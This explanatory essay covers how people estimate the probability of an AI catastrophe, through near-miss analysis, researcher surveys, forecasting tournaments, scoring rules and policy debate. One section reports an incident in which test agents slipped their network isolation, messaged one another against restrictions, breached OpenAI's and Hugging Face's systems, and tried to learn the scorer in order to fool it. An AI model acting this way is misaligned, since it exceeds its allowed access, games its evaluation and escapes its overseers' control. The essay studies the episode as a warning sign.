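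The objection looks especially strong for AI. Most people alive today were born before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and could have died since, so their survival is some evidence about the risk of the past few years. The shadow is also irrelevant to any disaster that leaves witnesses. If AI killed ten million people, billions of others would know about it. Of the four problems with the record, the shadow is the least important for AI.

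Craters on the Moon record asteroid impacts that would have killed everyone if they had hit Earth, so they provide evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened here. There is no similar outside record for AI.

### Why quiet years are still evidence

A short record without a catastrophe can still be evidence against a high estimate of the risk. If the annual risk is 1%, the probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or 95%. If the annual risk is 10%, that probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Five such years therefore favour the 1% estimate over the 10% estimate by about 1.6 to 1. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now give the 1% estimate a probability of 62%.

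The same five years without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against more extreme estimates of the risk. If the annual risk were 50%, the probability of five such years in a row would be only 3%, so they favour 1% over 50% by about 30 to 1. But they favour 0.1% over 1% by only 1.05 to 1. It would take about 24 years without a catastrophe to favour 1% over 10% by 10 to 1.

These ratios apply only to views about the systems that existed in those years. A researcher who expects a catastrophe only from much more capable AI also expected none in the last five years, so the absence of one is not evidence for or against that view.

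### Near misses and precursors

Industries with few accidents learn from near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems that collect extensive data on both accidents and near misses. Aviation investigators use a scheme to trace a cockpit mistake back through the crew's working conditions, their supervision and the airline's decisions. A near miss can have the same chain of causes as a fatal crash.

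In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an unclear procedure, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system open to the crews of every American airline.

Nuclear engineers also quantify near misses, using a method called precursor analysis. They take an event that happened, such as a reactor losing its outside power supply, note which safeguards failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining ones would have failed too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 and counts an event as a precursor if the probability of damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million.

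Suppose that 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. From those 1,000 reactor-years alone, the 95% bound is 3 in 1,000, or one accident in about 330 reactor-years. Now suppose the same reactors had 20 events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, and two that each had a 1 in 50 chance:

expected accidents = 20 × 1/1,000 + 2 × 1/50 = 0.06

Over 1,000 reactor-years, that is a rate of one accident in about 17,000 reactor-years. Although no core was ever damaged, the near misses make it possible to estimate the accident rate instead of only setting a loose upper limit on it.

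The accuracy of the estimate depends on the probabilities in it. Engineers can get some of these from years of tests on pumps, valves and generators, but they also need to know how often safeguards fail together. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that one program would work when another failed. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program.

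### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took actions no human had directed and obtained limited private data.

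OpenAI let researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine records of the agents' activity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

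The Hugging Face incident was an incident in the ordinary sense because two companies' systems were breached. Whether it was also a near miss for something much larger depends on what could have happened next. In the United case, a small change in height would have caused a fatal crash. It is much harder to say what kept the Hugging Face incident from becoming a catastrophe, or how close it came.

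The incident does show that many agents can act together against their developer's restrictions without anyone asking them to. A test that instructed agents to break into a network would have shown only that they were able to. The incident also shows that multiplying small probabilities as if failures were independent can mislead. Each of the 1,200 agents was supposed to be isolated in its own environment, but all of them used one shared service, and what one agent discovered there soon reached hundreds of others.

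The incident itself had precursors. OpenAI says that unauthorised messages between agents began in May, and that one of its teams noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access, late that month. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This resembles the Dulles case, where a warning existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

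The incident doesn't show how often such events happen, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests in which agents stayed within their limits. The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents with weaker safeguards and impossible tasks may well behave worse than the agents that customers use.

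It also does not show that the agents would have done something more harmful. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that question, or whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and concentrated on one week in July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes.

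OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* is more sceptical and argues that inflated claims about such events can obscure the real threats. Recorded Future sells security services, but its diagnosis is plausible. It is also compatible with OpenAI's, because better management might have stopped the agents in May, but the agents would still have needed to be stopped. An article from the Brussels university VUB objects to popular accounts that describe the agents as a series of "AI civilisations". The objection is fair, because an analyst can assess the danger from the agents' actions without assuming that they resemble a society.

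How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a pessimist would have given an event like this an 80% chance of happening by now and an optimist would have given it 40%. The incident then favours the pessimist's view by 2 to 1, which slightly outweighs the 1.6 to 1 in the optimist's favour from five quiet years. If the optimist would have given it only 5%, the incident favours the pessimist's view by 16 to 1. Few people wrote down such a probability in advance, and it is easy to misremember one afterwards.

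Precursor analysis would need one more quantity:

expected catastrophes = number of such incidents × probability that one of them becomes a catastrophe

The Hugging Face incident adds one to the first term. If the second is 1 in 10, a few more such incidents would make a catastrophe likely. If it is 1 in 100,000, the world could have hundreds of them and probably suffer nothing worse than expensive breaches. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have been willing to go further. An answer would narrow the range somewhat, but the second term also depends on whether the agents would have succeeded. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a backup generator fails to start, but no such records exist for the safeguards between a breach like this one and a global catastrophe,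 so any figure for the second term is a judgement.

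## How do people put a probability on an AI catastrophe?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have to ask people how likely they think one is. Some survey AI researchers or run forecasting tournaments, while others break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. The estimates range from well under 1% to about 50%, partly because people disagree about the danger and partly because they are often answering different questions.

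### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake.

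In the main question, respondents estimate how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Opinion probably changed less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Across all versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher. If two in every hundred had answered below 10% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so the mix of respondents may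 have changed too.

It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. "Disempowerment" could cover a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. Headlines tend to drop this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the press reported the 2023 median as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

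Committed campaigners are unlikely to have produced the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although critics often suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Other biases are still possible. The 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

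AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question. The first is general, the second asks only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third asks only about the next 100 years. In 2023 the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the other two. But the general version covers every catastrophe that the loss-of-control version does, as well as others. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with consistent views should not have given the narrower outcome a higher probability. The medians are therefore better read as rough indications than as measurements accurate to a few percentage points.

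### A tournament and a standing panel

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had months to consider questions like this, while survey respondents spend a few minutes. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

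Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

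The median superforecaster estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert estimated 3%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so their disagreement does not seem to have been mainly about what AI would do in the next few years. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that a person's general outlook, as well as their knowledge of AI, affects their estimate.

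Recruitment probably contributed too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers who discussed the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% therefore comes from a small group of experts who don't fairly represent their profession.

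The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

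| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

None of these is the panel's overall probability of a catastrophe, because each assumes a particular scenario. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, someone who accepted the figures for 2100 and thought rapid progress had a 25% chance would get

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

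Someone who gave rapid progress a 75% chance would get an overall estimate of 8%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still have estimates that differ by a factor of two.

In an earlier LEAP result, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. This is not the missing probability, because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. According to readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the figure as a plain probability, then corrected the wording after a critic objected.

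### Multiplying a chain of premises

A single number does not show where a forecaster expects things to go wrong. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
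| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its strategic position and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would do so but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
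| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the premises can make that much difference. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%.

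Eliezer Yudkowsky and other critics object that long chains bias the answer downwards, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call a step almost certain, so every extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth premise, AI systems have already done perhaps a trillion dollars of damage despite whatever safeguards people built. A forecaster who still pictures today's world will probably underestimate the probability of the next step. The chain also leaves out other routes, such as someone using AI to design a deadly virus, so even a perfect estimate of its product would understate the total risk.

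Defenders can reply that the multiplication is correct if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The bias comes from how people choose the numbers, and it can also work in the other direction. If a pessimist listed everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, the same reluctance to call any step nearly certain would make survival look unlikely.

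Forecasters can also check a chain by merging some of its steps. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his third, fourth and fifth premises gives about a 10% chance that these systems permanently disempower humanity, given that people can build them and have strong reasons to. Someone who accepts those probabilities but would directly estimate the chance at 40% has found an inconsistency, and must then decide which estimate to change. Chains seem most useful for finding where estimates conflict. For example, a chain can show that two people agree about when powerful AI will arrive but disagree about whether anyone can control it, which one survey answer from each would not reveal.

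### Putting the question to language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the general AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model for a probability, a 90% interval, a likely cause and a short explanation, then ran every query five times and averaged the answers.

The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave estimates from 0% to 70%. Averaging five runs narrows the models' spread somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

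This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and then adjust how the models respond. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Treating the models as independent would give a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, but the result would be a very precise estimate of something like an average of what people have already written.

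Some of Kauk's other results are harder to explain in this way. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models agreed with one another more closely but did not give higher estimates on average. Kauk says recent models may draw partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but that the data do not show this. Researchers could test the idea by training a model without any published estimates of the risk and seeing whether it still answered about 10%. Until someone does that, the study is much better evidence about what users will hear from a chatbot than about the risk itself.

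### What moves the number

The estimate can depend more on which outcome the question asks about than on anything else. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the same panel's median was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. A headline about "an AI disaster" could use any of these figures. The 2022 tournament also asked about risks from all causes together, and for those the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100.

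A longer horizon should also raise the estimate, since there is more time for something to go wrong. In LEAP's slow scenario, the median estimate rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100. The general AI Impacts question has no deadline, so respondents may count disasters centuries away.

Readers can easily miss the conditions attached to a forecast. A forecast that assumes no new regulation estimates the risk only in that case, even though the forecaster may expect governments to act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. When they assumed cost-effective safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

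*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The two surveys differed in several ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. The audience had chosen to attend, and they selected from ranges instead of writing a number. The question also included an added condition about AI progress being "unimpeded", and two years of rapid progress had passed since the survey of researchers.

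Even the format of the answer can affect people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for odds of "1 in X" after showing them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If experts were as easy to sway, every survey in this section would have a serious problem.

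AI Impacts doubts that the answer format greatly inflates AI researchers' estimates. It argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute also expects a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the topic. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is based on an experiment with experts. Wording does affect AI researchers' answers. In the 2024 survey, their median estimate of the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, it was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about human-level AI, also lists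 such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

### Combining the answers

Once people have answered, someone still has to turn their numbers into one. Suppose four forecasters give 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) ÷ 4 = 15.3%

The median is halfway between the two middle answers, or 5.5%. A third method, common among forecasters, uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% probability has odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. The geometric mean of the four odds is the fourth root of their product:

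(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.0326

probability = 0.0326 ÷ 1.0326 ≈ 3.2%

The same four opinions therefore give 15.3%, 5.5% or 3.2%. The methods also react differently when one forecaster changes their mind.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 90% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

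If the most optimistic forecaster divides their estimate by a hundred, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two-thirds. If the highest estimate rises from 50% to 90%, the mean rises by ten percentage points. The median stays the same in both cases, which protects it from wild guesses but also means it can fail to reflect a well-informed person's unusual view.

None of these methods is simply correct. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the right model of the world and wants to calculate expected harm. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage that, if new evidence doubles all four forecasters' odds of catastrophe, it gives the same answer whether the odds are doubled before or after combining them. The mean gives 21.8% if each forecaster's odds are doubled before averaging, but 26.5% if the odds are doubled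 afterward.

The geometric mean of odds also fails when anyone answers 0%, because one zero makes the product zero. At least one in twenty researchers gave that answer in 2023, so an analyst would have to drop or alter those answers first. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that combining AI Impacts' answers about dates also requires several judgement calls. For the 2024 question about extinction or disempowerment, a journalist can accurately report either the median of 10% or the mean of 18%, and the two figures will give readers quite different impressions.

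### Percentages from named researchers

In autumn 2026 several prominent researchers publicly gave their own estimates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. His estimate shows that at least one person with inside knowledge of the field considers extinction about as likely as not. The sentence gives no date or conditions, and readers cannot tell from the percentage alone how he reached it or how easily new evidence would change it.

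Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. This is compatible with Irving's higher estimate, because someone could believe that there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years and a 50% chance eventually.

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's ten-year horizon correctly in the article, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which had about four years left in September 2026. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years and about 2.6% a year over four. The summary also attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", as if it were a shared finding.

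Such figures cannot replace a survey either, because people who expect a disaster have more reason to speak out. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Irving. The organisers found participants through their own contacts and say that the group is not representative. One of the twelve, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that number absurdly high. He presumably meant that the risk is far too high to accept, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether he finds it alarming or reassuring.

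Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it" just before he repeated the figure.

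## Can a forecast be checked as an observed disparity can?

Anyone with the court records from Broward County can recalculate the false positive rates for COMPAS, the risk score in the best-known fairness dispute. Forecasters can check probabilities in a similar way for events that happen often and soon, but they have no records from which to recalculate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They have to judge an estimate like that by indirect evidence, such as how accurate the person who made it has been on other questions.

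### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 20% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain (*A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, 2022).

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on two days out of ten. Maya gives a 20% chance of rain every day, so she is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from her forecasts when to carry an umbrella. Tom says 90% on the two wet days and 10% on the eight dry ones. Ruth says 0% every day. Two common scores compare them, and on both a lower score is better:

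Brier score = average of (probability of rain − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

| | Wet days | Dry days | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Tom | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ruth | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | Infinite |

Tom is a little too cautious, since it rained every time he said 90%, but he easily beats Maya. Ruth does only slightly worse than Maya on the Brier score, but her logarithmic score is infinite because she gave zero probability to something that happened. *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (2023) uses the name "surprisal" for the logarithmic score.

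Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster does best by stating her real credence. For the Brier score, call her real credence q and the number she reports p. She expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p equals q. The penalty for a small exaggeration is also small. If she believes the probability is 0.38% and says 3%, her expected score worsens by only 0.0007.

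### One event that has not happened

Neither score can be calculated without an outcome, and a forecast about extinction by 2100 may not have one until then. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promising a bonus for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm pays no bonus, so the employee does best to say zero whatever the real risk.

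Even a century without a catastrophe would say little about which forecaster was right. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If nothing happens, the superforecaster will have given that result a probability of 99.62% and the expert 97%. The evidence would favour the superforecaster by 1.027 to 1. To reach odds of 20 to 1, someone would need n independent cases in which nothing happened:

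(0.9962 ÷ 0.97)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20 ÷ ln(0.9962 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 112.4

That means 113 cases, and there is only one. Telling 30% from 60% by the same standard would take just six.

Analysts can sometimes check many small probabilities by adding them up and comparing the total with what happened. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, does this with a 2014 study that asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of their ranges add up to 1.23 attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4. There was apparently one attack, which Clancy notes fits the low estimates best. But if attacks are independent and the true expected number is 2.75, the probability of at most one attack in the decade is still about 24%. For 5.4 it is about 3%. The record is therefore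 evidence against the highest estimates but gives little basis for choosing between the others. Even this limited check was possible only because the experts had judged many groups, each with its own chance to attack.

### A record on other questions

The tournament's organisers hoped that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

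Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

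Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the four questions below were about scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Result that occurred | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
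| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four ratios between the columns gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is right only if the four results were independent. All four depended on how fast the same technology improved, so someone who underestimated that would have missed them all. The evidence is therefore probably much closer in strength to a single ratio, between 2 and 4 to 1.

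The experts' advantage also disappears on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts may simply have expected more technical progress in every field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

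The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But 38 questions measure skill poorly, so a real but modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster competes over 50 questions against one whose forecasts contain a good deal of random error. The worse forecaster still wins 24% of the time.

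More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even forecasters with a perfect record on such questions might not be accurate about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

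### Scoring by agreement

If nobody can compare a forecast with the truth, an organiser can compare it with other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into separate teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to look hard for the right answer, her best strategy is to look for it too.

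They tested the idea in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known. A sample of 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In a control group, a lottery decided who won. The median error score, on a scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people scored on agreement with the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the agreement group did slightly worse than the outcome group but still better than the control group.

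This is good evidence that rewarding agreement makes people try harder when they can find relevant information. It is weaker evidence about questions nobody can answer. Lehmann points out that the participants had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, not of another group like their own, and may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. They also had public data on every topic and were forecasting less than four weeks ahead.

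Karger and colleagues explain how the method could go wrong. Suppose three people must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them gains by switching alone. The lazy answer stops being stable if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. The last condition doesn't hold for extinction from AI, since the superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament still disagreed widely after months of argument.

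Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from reporting what only they know. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph should label it "lynx" if she expects the other players not to know the species. A researcher with unusual evidence about AI would have the same reason to leave it out. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information, so that someone on the other side will probably have found the same evidence. That works for an obscure article but less well for a judgement that takes years of experience to form.

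Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. However, in one experiment he describes, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Clancy takes this as one reason to trust the superforecasters over the experts on engineered diseases. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so a participant whose own estimate is near the middle may predict other people's forecasts well without knowing more about the risk. Clancy also relied on some thin evidence about track records, and wrote before the tournament's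 first results showed the two groups performing equally well.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They start from the principle that a legitimate government owes people reasons they could not reasonably reject when it restricts their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models. A probability is not a reason, so forecasters have to be able to explain how they arrived at it.

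A forecast could be based on past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But nothing that has happened is much like extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a perfect comparison group. They think the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are much too different to use, because neither shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it.

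A forecast can also rest on theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart.

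A good track record could justify trusting a forecaster who gives no explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections does not show skill at predicting extinction, and that no practical record would reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Showing with 95% confidence that the exact forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

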